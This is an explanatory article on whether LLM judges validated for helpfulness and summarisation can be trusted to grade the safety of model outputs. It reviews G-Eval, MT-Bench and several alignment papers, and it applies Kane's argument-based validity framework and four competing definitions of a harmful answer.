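# Using an LLM judge validated on helpfulness and summarisation to evaluate safety

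## What an LLM judge is and how quality judges came to grade safety

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from text to produce text, such as answers, summaries, translations and computer code. Researchers who build or compare these models have to grade their outputs, and since about 2023 they have often used another language model to do this. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or classify a language model's outputs.

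The judge receives the user's question, one or more answers to it, and usually a rubric (the written criteria and scale to apply). It can score a single answer (say, from 1 to 5), pick the better of two answers, or attach a label such as "refusal" or "full compliance". Researchers then combine the verdicts from many questions into a mean score, a win rate (the share of comparisons that one model wins) or the percentage of answers with a given label. Some mix the formats by having the judge score two answers side by side and counting the higher score as a win.

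The best-known LLM judges graded quality. In 2023, G-Eval used GPT-4 to rate texts such as summaries on criteria like coherence, and the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues used it to grade chat answers. Both studies compared GPT-4's grades with those of human raters. A quality judge is an LLM judge whose published validation covers helpfulness, summarisation or general answer quality. A safety judge is an LLM judge that decides whether an output is harmful, whatever its validation covers. One model can be both, because changing the prompt is enough to turn a quality judge into a safety judge.

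### What a safety evaluation reports

Safety evaluators give a model risky requests and report how often, or how badly, it gives a harmful answer. When they use an attack, a trick meant to get past the model's refusals, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which they judge that the attack produced a harmful answer. Some evaluators also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

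*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested 24 models from 2023 and 2024 on five safety benchmarks. One, on social bias, is multiple choice and needs no judge. The other four require free-text answers, which do need one. They contain 100 plainly unsafe prompts (SimpleSafetyTests), 321 harmful requests (HarmBench), 450 safe and unsafe prompts (XSTest), and 38,961 attacks from a collection by the AI company Anthropic. A model's result on these four is the mean of the scores from two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and a higher score means less harm.

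People can do this reading, and SimpleSafetyTests labelled the answers of 15 models by hand. But 24 models answering every attack in the Anthropic collection would produce more than 900,000 answers, and Kaiyom and colleagues gave scale and reproducibility as their reasons for automating. A second laboratory can rerun the same judge with the same prompt more easily than it can rehire the same raters, who may also grade differently the second time.

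The team chose the two judges because they had performed strongly on existing benchmarks and because other candidates sometimes refused to grade. When grading one weak model's answers to HarmBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict only 72.8% of the time, mostly because it declined to handle harmful text, while GPT-4o always returned one. The team pointed out that such failures do not arise in popular quality benchmarks, which cover uncontroversial subjects such as programming, mathematics and translation, so quality grading had not exposed the problem. The 72.8% figure measures how often a verdict was returned, not how often it was correct, and the team published no figure for how often its two judges agreed with human labels of harm. All these models have long since been superseded.

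### Construct, validation, reliability, validity

Most of the terms for discussing this problem come from educational and psychological testing. A construct is the property that a score is meant to measure. For a driving test, it is the ability to drive safely, which the examiner has to infer from half an hour on the road. Coherence and harmfulness are both constructs, as is "alignment with human values", though it is much less clearly defined.

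Validation is the evidence offered for trusting a judge's scores. A cook can validate a new thermometer by checking whether it reads 100 °C in boiling water. For an LLM judge, the evidence is usually how closely it agrees with a set of human ratings.

Reliability is how stable scores are when the same thing is measured again. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 74 and 68 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. A school may have excellent evidence that its spelling test measures spelling, but that evidence doesn't justify using the test to pick the football team. So it makes little sense to call a judge "validated" without saying what it was validated for.

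Domain extrapolation means trusting a judge on one kind of judgement because it was validated on another. A town would be doing this if it sent a restaurant critic to inspect kitchens for food poisoning risks because diners had trusted the critic's reviews for years. The town couldn't tell from those reviews how many contaminated kitchens the critic would pass. The critic might still do well, since care over flavour and care over hygiene probably go together to some extent.

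### Borrowed validation in published papers

Much of this extrapolation happens in alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. A typical paper proposes a new training method and has to show that the resulting model is better, which includes being less harmful. Papers often test their methods on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of paired answers in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless answer in each pair.

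Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case in *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*. They trained a small model on critiques, rewrites and preferences, and tested it on 100 questions, 100 dialogues from HH-RLHF and 100 Reddit posts to summarise. To justify using GPT-4 as a judge, they cited the MT-Bench study and *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* as showing that it grades chat answers well and agrees with human preferences. They had GPT-4 score every output from 1 to 5, and interpreted a higher score as better alignment with human values.

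The cited agreement concerned which chat answer people prefer, but the new score is supposed to measure conformity with human values. The score is also an odd mixture, because a summary of a Reddit post counts towards it in the same way as a reply to a dangerous request. The paper's best model averaged 4.37, compared with 3.49 for the starting model and 2.83 for the reference answers in the original datasets.

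Yu and colleagues used a reward model and human raters as well as GPT-4. The reward model, a separate program trained to predict human preferences, was their primary metric, and they acknowledged that automated judges favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. They also had people compare the leading models. These people preferred the best model's output to the reference answer in 78.2% of cases and the reference in 11.6%, so humans and GPT-4 ranked those two the same way. This supports the overall ranking but does not validate GPT-4 as a judge, because they did not report how often GPT-4 and a human agreed on the same pair, or any separate human rating of harm. They also noted that human and GPT-4 preferences diverged on summarisation.

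Other papers do the blending inside the prompt. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, asked whether a very small model could replace human annotators in labelling training data. For part of the evaluation, they used GPT-4 "as a proxy for human evaluation" on 100 prompts from HH-RLHF. Their printed prompt instructs GPT-4 to rate the "harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail" of two answers and give each a single overall score from 1 to 10. They took the wording from a 2024 paper by Khanov and colleagues on a method called ARGS. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, reused the wording with small changes to evaluate a method that steers a model's answers without retraining the model.

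The three criteria conflict when a request is dangerous, though they hardly do for an ordinary question, such as the one about caffeine withdrawal that Tao and Li print as their sample. If one model refuses a dangerous request in a sentence and another supplies careful instructions, a hypothetical judge that rated each criterion out of 10 might give the refusal 10 for harmlessness, 2 for helpfulness and 1 for detail, and the instructions 1, 9 and 9. With equal weights, the refusal averages 4.3 and the instructions 6.3, so the harmful answer wins. GPT-4 may well have put much more weight on harm than that, but the prompt sets no weights, and we can't work out from a single score which ones the judge applied. A higher win rate could therefore come from safer answers or just from more detailed ones.

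Tao and Li tested the judge's reliability by asking GPT-4 ten times which answer in each pair was more helpful and less harmful. They recorded the share of votes that went to the majority choice, where 0.5 is an even split and 1 is unanimity. The average was 0.84 on pairs where the small model had agreed with the human label and 0.66 where it had not. This test measures only consistency, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 1.

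They compared the small model's choices with human labels, but their account of the evaluation includes no such comparison for GPT-4's ratings of harm. They could argue that the human labels are so noisy that agreement with them would be weak validation. As some evidence of noise, they report that a reward model agreed with the small model in 44.3% of the pairs where the small model's choice differed from the human's. But the reward model is also an automated grader, and distrust of human labels is hard to reconcile with calling GPT-4 a proxy for human evaluation.

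Wang and colleagues had a sensible reason for using GPT-4 as a second grader. Their method searches for answers that a reward model scores highly, so that model's own scores could overstate how good the answers are. A second grader guards against this, but it may not recognise harm. They refer to the ARGS protocol when describing their metrics, but report no comparison with human safety ratings there or beside the printed prompt. They also tested on the 1,024 HH-RLHF prompts with the longest preferred answers, where a criterion like "level of detail" could have a large effect on the scores.

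Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, were more careful about safety. They also cited the MT-Bench study and a paper by Rafailov and colleagues as precedent for using a GPT-4 judge, and their prompt combined helpfulness, safety and conciseness into one win rate. But they then measured safety separately by running a toxicity classifier, a small model trained to detect insults, threats and similar language, on the answers to the most unsafe prompts.

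Across five models, the new method and an older one called oPPO had almost the same GPT-4 win rate, 32.3% and 31.7%, but their safety results differed. On the most unsafe tenth of the prompts, the classifier marked the new method's answers as less safe than the reference in 28.2% of checks, against 36.6% for oPPO. The new method was trained to satisfy that same classifier, so the gap does not prove that its answers were safer. It does show that two methods can have nearly the same blended score and still differ by eight points on a separate safety measure. This is partly because most of the prompts gave little occasion for harm.

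Badrinath and colleagues also ran the classifier over their training data. In 22.2% of the pairs, it rated the answer people preferred as less safe than the one they rejected. The threshold for counting a difference was very low, so many of those differences must be trivial. Still, the result counts against treating agreement with human preferences as agreement about safety, because those preferences do not reliably favour the safer answer.

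### A listing among tools for trustworthy AI

Quality judges also reach people who never read these papers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists tools and metrics for organisations that want their systems to be robust, secure and safe, among other things. Its entry for G-Eval is filed under robustness and explainability. The stated reason for the robustness label is that G-Eval gives repeatable scores for properties such as correctness and coherence, which a team can use to notice when a system gets worse or behaves inconsistently.

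That use is defensible, and the entry doesn't claim that G-Eval detects harm. It describes applications such as summarisation, dialogue and translation. The entry also warns that relying on language models introduces arbitrariness and bias, and it calls for careful validation. A disclaimer on the page states that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools. The risk is that a hurried reader will find a quality metric in a catalogue of trustworthy AI, under a heading that sounds like safety, and take its listing there as evidence that it measures safety.

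### The inference in question

Someone who uses a quality judge to grade safety starts from the finding that the judge's scores agreed with human ratings of quality on one set of outputs. They then conclude that its scores show which outputs in another set are harmful. The construct has changed from quality to harm, and the outputs have usually changed too, from summaries and everyday chat to answers that an attacker has tried to extract.

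Two kinds of evidence could justify that conclusion. The direct kind is a local check in which people competent to recognise the harm label a sample of the outputs in question, and the researcher reports how many harmful outputs the judge missed and how many safe ones it flagged. The indirect kind would show that judges which agree with people about quality also agree with them about harm, closely enough that agreement on quality predicts agreement on harm. To claim that one method is safer than another, a researcher must also show that the judge's errors are small compared with the difference between the methods and do not favour either method.

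## What the original validations of G-Eval and MT-Bench established

The figures from G-Eval and MT-Bench are out of date, because both relied on GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Researchers still cite both studies, but the kinds of judgment the human raters made in each one limit what anyone can infer from it.

### How G-Eval produces a score

Before 2023, researchers mostly graded summaries with metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. These metrics need a reference for every text, and their scores correlate only weakly with human ratings. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed asking a language model for the rating instead.

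The G-Eval prompt opens with a task introduction, which tells the model that it will receive one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric. The evaluation criteria come next. For coherence, they set a scale from 1 to 5 and explain that a summary should build into an organised body of information and not just be a heap of related facts. The researcher then adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes the steps. For coherence, it wrote three: identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.

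The researcher combines all of this with the article and the summary. The prompt ends with a form containing "Coherence: ___", and the model fills in the blank with a number.

Liu and colleagues found two problems with using that number directly. On some tasks the model gave nearly everything the same rating, such as 3 out of 5, and it usually gave whole numbers even when they asked for decimals. Many summaries therefore tied. Their solution was to use the probability that the model assigns to each possible rating. The final score is the sum of each rating times its probability:

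score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

GPT-4 did not disclose these probabilities at the time, so the team estimated them. They ran the same prompt 20 times, at a setting where the model picks each rating as often as its probability implies, and counted the results. Here is an invented example for one summary:

| Rating | Times in 20 runs | Estimated probability | Rating × probability |
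|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 3.25 |

Suppose a second summary gets five 2s, twelve 3s and three 4s, for a score of 2.90. The most common rating for both summaries is 3, so they would tie on that rating alone, but the weighted score ranks the first one higher. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the score. In this example, the estimate would typically be about 0.16 away from the value that an unlimited number of runs would give.

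### What a rank correlation of 0.5 means

Liu and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings mainly using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 if the judge and the human raters put the texts in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. For n texts without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks.

Suppose people rank five summaries, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D, E, and the judge ranks them C, B, A, E, D. A and C are each two places out, and D and E are each one place out. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The judge separated the three better summaries from the two worse ones and ordered six of the ten pairs correctly. But someone who used it to remove the worst summary would remove D and keep E.

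If the judge's scores and the human scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that the judge and the people agree on which of two randomly chosen texts is better about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. That is useful for comparing two systems over hundreds of texts, because many of the errors cancel out, but much less useful for a verdict on one text.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the judge's scores are at the right level. If people give five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5, ρ is a perfect 1, even though the judge gave 4.1 to a summary that people gave 1. This is one reason correlation is the wrong statistic for a safety threshold.

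### The three sets of ratings behind G-Eval

Liu and colleagues collected no new ratings for their main tests. They used three existing sets.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) gathered the summaries that 16 models had written of 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences), consistency (whether the article supports everything in the summary) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content).

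Even the experts found this hard, and their agreement was only 0.41 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and rechecked the outlying ones. The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so a judge's agreement "with humans" on this dataset depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

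G-Eval with GPT-4 reached a ρ of 0.582 for coherence, 0.507 for consistency, 0.506 for fluency and 0.547 for relevance. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.514, but these four figures average 0.536. An earlier version of the paper had 0.455 for fluency and the same reported average, so they seem to have revised the fluency figure without updating the average. Both averages are higher than those of ROUGE (at most 0.205) and UniEval, a smaller model built for evaluation (0.474).

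Most of that agreement came from GPT-4 itself. With a prompt that asked only for a score from 1 to 5, without the introduction, criteria or steps, the four correlations averaged 0.465. The full procedure added about 0.07. Anyone who uses a different model would therefore need to validate the judge again, even if the prompt stayed the same.

SummEval also contains few serious failures. Fabbri and colleagues report the experts' average ratings for 17 systems, including a simple baseline, and 12 of them scored above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency. A judge can correlate reasonably well with such ratings without being tested much on whether it catches bad cases.

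Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on dialogue using Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations grounded in supplied facts. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had taken 60 of these conversations and gathered six possible next replies for each, four from a language model and two from people. Three dialogue researchers rated each of the 360 replies. G-Eval used four of the USR scales, which cover whether a reply sounds natural, follows from the conversation, is interesting and uses the supplied fact. Its average ρ was 0.588, ranging from 0.551 for use of the fact to 0.631 for interest.

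That is about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. On the same four scales, the correlation between pairs of raters ran from 0.49 to 0.71 and averaged 0.58. The comparison is rough because matching the average of three raters is easier than matching one, and Liu and colleagues don't specify which they used.

The replies also differed greatly in quality. The newly written human replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, and the model's replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. A judge that could only tell the human replies from the model's would get much of the order right. GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, scored 0.585, almost the same as GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues concluded that this benchmark was relatively easy.

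QAGS comes closest to a safety question, because its raters were looking for a defect. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) showed crowd workers 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 from XSum, a news dataset whose summaries paraphrase more freely. Three workers read each summary beside its article and decided, yes or no, whether each sentence was consistent with the article. Each summary's score was the average of the majority votes on its sentences. Agreement between the workers was 0.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 on the XSum summaries.

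G-Eval's prompt for this test is also a yes/no question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. G-Eval's ρ was 0.685 on the first group and 0.537 on the second, for an average of 0.611. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the average fell to 0.461, which suggests that the strength of the model matters more for finding this kind of defect than for rating chat replies.

Here, too, Liu and colleagues reported only correlations. They did not count how many inconsistent summaries GPT-4 missed or how many consistent ones it wrongly marked down, which a safety evaluator would want to know. Consistency also means fidelity to the source, so an accurate summary of a bomb-making manual would deserve the top consistency score.

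### A preference for machine-written summaries

Liu and colleagues also checked whether G-Eval favours text written by language models. They used another team's dataset, in which people compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or considered the two equally good, and then had G-Eval score every summary.

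G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average in all three groups, including the one where people had preferred the human summaries. The gaps were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4. The judge followed human opinion to some extent, since it scored human summaries higher when people preferred them than when they didn't. But it also seems to have slightly favoured machine text.

However, the raters who compared these summaries hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance. If different raters might easily have reversed many of the preferences, G-Eval's disagreement with those preferences is weak evidence of error. Liu and colleagues offered the raters' low agreement as one explanation for this disagreement. They also suggested that a model may apply the same idea of a good summary when it grades as when it writes.

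Noisy ratings can explain why the three groups looked so similar, but not why GPT-3.5 scored higher in every one. Either its summaries were slightly better in a way the raters did not consistently notice, or the judge was biased, and this experiment can't show which. The uncertainty matters when comparing two methods, because such a bias would favour whichever method produces text more like the judge's own. Liu and colleagues also warned that models trained on such a judge's scores could fit the judge's criteria instead of the task's real ones.

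### Agreement on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied chat answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided evenly among writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

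Six models, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs under nearly the same instructions. The task was to decide which assistant followed the user's instructions and answered the question better, taking into account helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

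Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It had collected around 30,000 votes in a month, and the team compared GPT-4's verdicts with a sample of 3,000.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defines agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type gives the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first question of each MT-Bench pair, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time. Papers that cite this study as validation usually rely on these numbers.

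The main agreement figures in "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", including GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, exclude ties. A verdict counted as a tie if the judge declared one or if its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on MT-Bench and 64% on Chatbot Arena, where guessing would give 33%. People agreed with each other 63% of the time on MT-Bench. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the comparisons, so the 85% applies only when both the judge and the human had a clear preference. Ties could be very common in safety comparisons, because two models may both refuse a request or both comply with it.

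GPT-4 appears to agree with people more often than people agree with each other, but Zheng and colleagues explained that this is partly because of how agreement is calculated. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3. They therefore also calculated how often an individual agrees with the majority, which is the highest score any judge could reach. That maximum was 90%, and GPT-4 scored 85%.

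Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Tests of a new safety method usually compare two versions of the same model, so agreement would tend to be near the lower end of that range. Some of the agreement may come from surface features, such as length, that influence both human and LLM judgments.

Another result shows that raters held these preferences weakly. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the team showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said it was in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. This matters little for a travel blog post, since sensible people can prefer different ones. It would be more worrying if raters checking for dangerous content were persuaded as easily.

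### The biases that Zheng and colleagues reported

The team tested for position bias by generating two similar answers to each question and asking the judge to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When a judge's verdict changed with the order, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Using similar answers made the test deliberately hard. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 was consistent 98.8% of the time. To deal with the bias in their main results, the team ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

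*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for verbosity bias by padding 23 answers that contained a numbered list. Each padded answer had a reworded copy of the list, with no new information, before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

The MT-Bench validation did not establish whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the data were limited.

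The mathematics test is perhaps the most relevant to safety. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten questions with the answers in both orders, and it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Sometimes it copied a mistake from the wrong answer even though it could solve the problem when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own solution first reduced the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had produced independently reduced them to 3. So a wrong answer can mislead a judge that is able to solve the problem on its own. An answer that presents dangerous instructions as harmless might mislead a judge in a similar way, though the team didn't test that.

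"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" states that it "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety", and anticipates that similar methods will work for honesty and harmlessness with a modified prompt. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts is not evidence for it.

### How later papers reused SummEval

SummEval has since become a standard test for new LLM judges, which are often validated by their correlation with its ratings. This assumes that the judge and the original raters measured the same thing. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared how three papers measured fluency on this dataset and found that each did it differently.

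Fabbri and colleagues showed their raters five summaries together and asked them to score fluency from 1 to 5, defined as whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical. G-Eval, one of the three papers, used its own definition, which added spelling and word choice, and a scale from 1 to 3. The second paper kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a word for interruptions in speech, and used scales of both 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. The third gave no definition and asked either which of two summaries was more fluent or for a score from 1 to 10. None of the three showed the judge five summaries at once.

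Changing only the rating scale has little effect on a rank correlation, but changing the definition of what is being rated is a bigger problem. Two papers can both report a correlation with SummEval's fluency ratings even though their judges used different definitions of fluency, and a reader can't tell whether the higher correlation comes from a better judge or a different definition.

G-Eval's coherence prompt repeats SummEval's definition but still has a milder form of this problem. The steps the model wrote for it include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval's raters would have counted under relevance. The judge's scores still correlated with the coherence ratings at 0.582, possibly because both the judge and the raters were partly responding to a general impression of quality. Fabbri and colleagues suspected this of their crowd workers, whose scores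 were similar across all four dimensions. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges confused fluency with relevance and followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. If judges score this way, replacing "coherence" with "harmlessness" in the prompt may change what the judge measures by less than the researcher expects.

### What each validation covered and omitted

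The size of these datasets also matters. If one reply in a thousand were harmful, a sample of 360 replies, the size of the Topical-Chat set, would contain no harmful replies about 70% of the time. The table lists what people judged in each validation and how far that validation covered five things a safety judge has to handle.

| Validation | What people judged | Harmful requests | Refusals | Adversarial outputs | Yes/no decisions | Rare events |
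|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of news summaries | None | None | None | None; ratings from 1 to 5 | Not tested; few summaries had serious faults |
| Topical-Chat | Naturalness, fit, interest and use of a fact in chat replies | Not tested | Not tested | None | One yes/no scale (use of the fact), reported as a correlation | Not tested; 360 replies |
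| QAGS | Whether the article supports each sentence of a summary | None | None | None | Yes, but reported as a correlation, without error rates | Not tested; 474 summaries |
| MT-Bench | Which of two answers is better | No such category | Not tested | 23 padded answers; none disguised harm | 20 trials on wrong mathematics answers; otherwise a choice between two answers | Not tested |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers a user prefers | Possible, since users chose the questions, but not analysed separately | Not analysed separately | Not tested | None; a choice between two answers | Not tested |

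## Stating the safety claim and the assumptions it needs

Suppose a researcher gives the same 300 harmful requests to two models and has an LLM judge label every answer. The judge labels 18 of model A's answers as harmful (6%) and 30 of model B's (10%). The researcher concludes from these labels that model A is safer.

Validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the instrument that produces them, so it isn't enough to ask whether the judge is valid. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, explained that this is because scores depend on who takes a test and in what setting, as well as on its questions. He added that general evidence about what a test measures may also need support from specific evidence that the test is relevant and useful for its intended purpose. He was writing about exams and psychological tests, but he counted any summary of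 consistent behaviour as a score, which would include an LLM judge's labels.

On a rival account, a measurement is valid if it corresponds to the real attribute. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats this as compatible with Messick's kind of account, since the first concerns what makes a measurement right and the second concerns how anyone could know that it is. A researcher defending a safety claim needs Messick's kind of account.

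### From verdicts to a decision

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) turned the principle into a procedure. The researcher first writes out the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions leading from the scores to the conclusion, and then builds a validity argument, the case for believing that chain. Kane complained that the testing profession had plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kind to collect, so people were tempted to collect whatever was easiest.

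The later form of the chain has four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) discusses this form at length.

Scoring turns each answer into a label. The researcher assumes that the judge labels as "harmful" the answers that are harmful in the sense used in the conclusion, and that its mistakes do not favour either model. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for teachers of medicine and similar fields, lists the usual evidence for this step: how the developers wrote and tested the wording and scoring options, and how they chose and trained the raters. For an LLM judge, the most direct evidence comes from comparing its labels with human labels of harm on the study's own answers from both models.

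Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes a judge whose mistakes favoured one side, though it was assessing false statements, not harm. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one had instructions naming the wrong destination. The judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. When the agents could read each other's full messages, the judge's error score rose from 0.289 to 0.554. In an earlier version of the study, Rodrigues interpreted this rise as false beliefs spreading through the team.

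Most of the extra flags seem to have gone to agents that were only reporting the mistake, for instance by pointing out that the booking record named a different city from the task. Three other LLM judges relabelled the outputs, counting only what each agent asserted as its own view. With their labels, the increase of 0.265 became a difference of −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to 0.004). The original judge made more mistakes in one condition than in the other, and running more trials would not have removed that bias. The correction is provisional, because it rests on ten trials of the full-message condition and no human has yet checked the labels. But a safety judge could fail in the same way. A model that explains why a request is dangerous mentions more dangerous things than one that declines briefly, so a judge that reacts to those mentions would score the explanation lower.

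Generalisation extends the result from these 300 requests to all requests of the same kind. The researcher assumes that the sample is large and varied enough, and that running the test again would give much the same result. The evidence for this is the sampling plan, the sample size and the consistency of repeated gradings. This step looks weak in the example. If the requests were a random sample and the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the four-point gap would be about 4.3 points, so the true gap could be zero. Comparing the models request by request might narrow the margin, but the margin would be wider if the 300 requests were 30 ideas reworded ten times each.

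The extrapolation step assumes that a model which behaves better on requests written by researchers also behaves better with real users and attackers. Supporting evidence could include a close match between the test requests and real ones, or a correlation between test scores and confirmed cases of misuse. Some bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user during a long task, shows only across a whole transcript, so a test of single answers provides little evidence about it. Domain extrapolation, despite its name, weakens the argument earlier, at the scoring step, because nobody has checked that the judge's labels track harm.

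The decision might be to release model A, or to publish the claim that its training method works. Either decision assumes that a four-point gap is worth acting on and that the judge's errors are tolerable. The researcher would need to know how serious the harmful answers were, how often each model refused harmless requests, and what would follow from a wrong choice. If A's 18 harmful answers were all serious and most of B's 30 were crude jokes, choosing A could be a mistake. How much each kind of error matters also differs between users. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that when readers apply their own weights to the errors, or their own estimate of how common harmful requests are, they are putting the results to a new use that needs its own evidence.

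A more modest claim needs less support. "The judge flagged fewer of A's answers on these 300 requests" only reports the result, while "A is safer than B" depends on every step from that result to real use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes this as a trade-off between how general a conclusion is and how much evidence it requires.

Sound evidence for two separate steps may also fail to form one argument. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a case from legal research in which this can happen with a benchmark result and a study of real deployment. The same could happen to a safety paper that cites one study showing that its judge grades summaries well and another showing that its harmful requests are realistic. Neither study shows that the judge recognises harmful answers to those requests.

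*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, advises researchers to focus on the most questionable assumption in the argument. When a judge validated on helpfulness and summarisation is used to evaluate safety, that assumption is usually in the scoring step.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Checking the scoring step requires first deciding what counts as harmful. Evaluators use at least four definitions, and each produces a different measurement.

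In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model for a plan to hide income from the tax office. The model begins, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." It then offers a plan anyway, but the plan consists of remarks such as "be discreet" and would not hide anything. It ends by falsely assuring the user that nobody has to declare cash income.

| Definition of a harmful answer | What the evaluator checks | Verdict on this answer |
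|---|---|---|
| Failure to refuse | Does the answer decline the request? | Safe, because it declines in its first sentence |
| Compliance with a harmful request | Does the answer go on to attempt what the user asked for? | Harmful, because it offers a plan |
| Usable harmful content | Could someone do harm with what the answer supplies? | Safe, because the plan would not work |
| Bad advice in a regulated field | Would a competent tax adviser call the advice wrong and risky? | Harmful, because the claim about cash is false |

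All four verdicts are reasonable under the definitions beside them. A judge that agreed perfectly with human labels under one definition would therefore disagree with labels under another, and the choice of definition could change which of two models looks safer. For example, a model that apologises and then complies does well if the evaluator looks for refusals, while checking for usable content favours a model that tries to help with everything but knows very little.

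Bad advice differs most from the others because it needs no harmful request. Someone may ask in good faith whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine and be endangered by a confident wrong answer. An attack success rate does not count this case, since there was no attack. A judge also needs some knowledge of the subject, such as tax, to recognise bad advice about it, whereas ordinary reading is enough to recognise a refusal.

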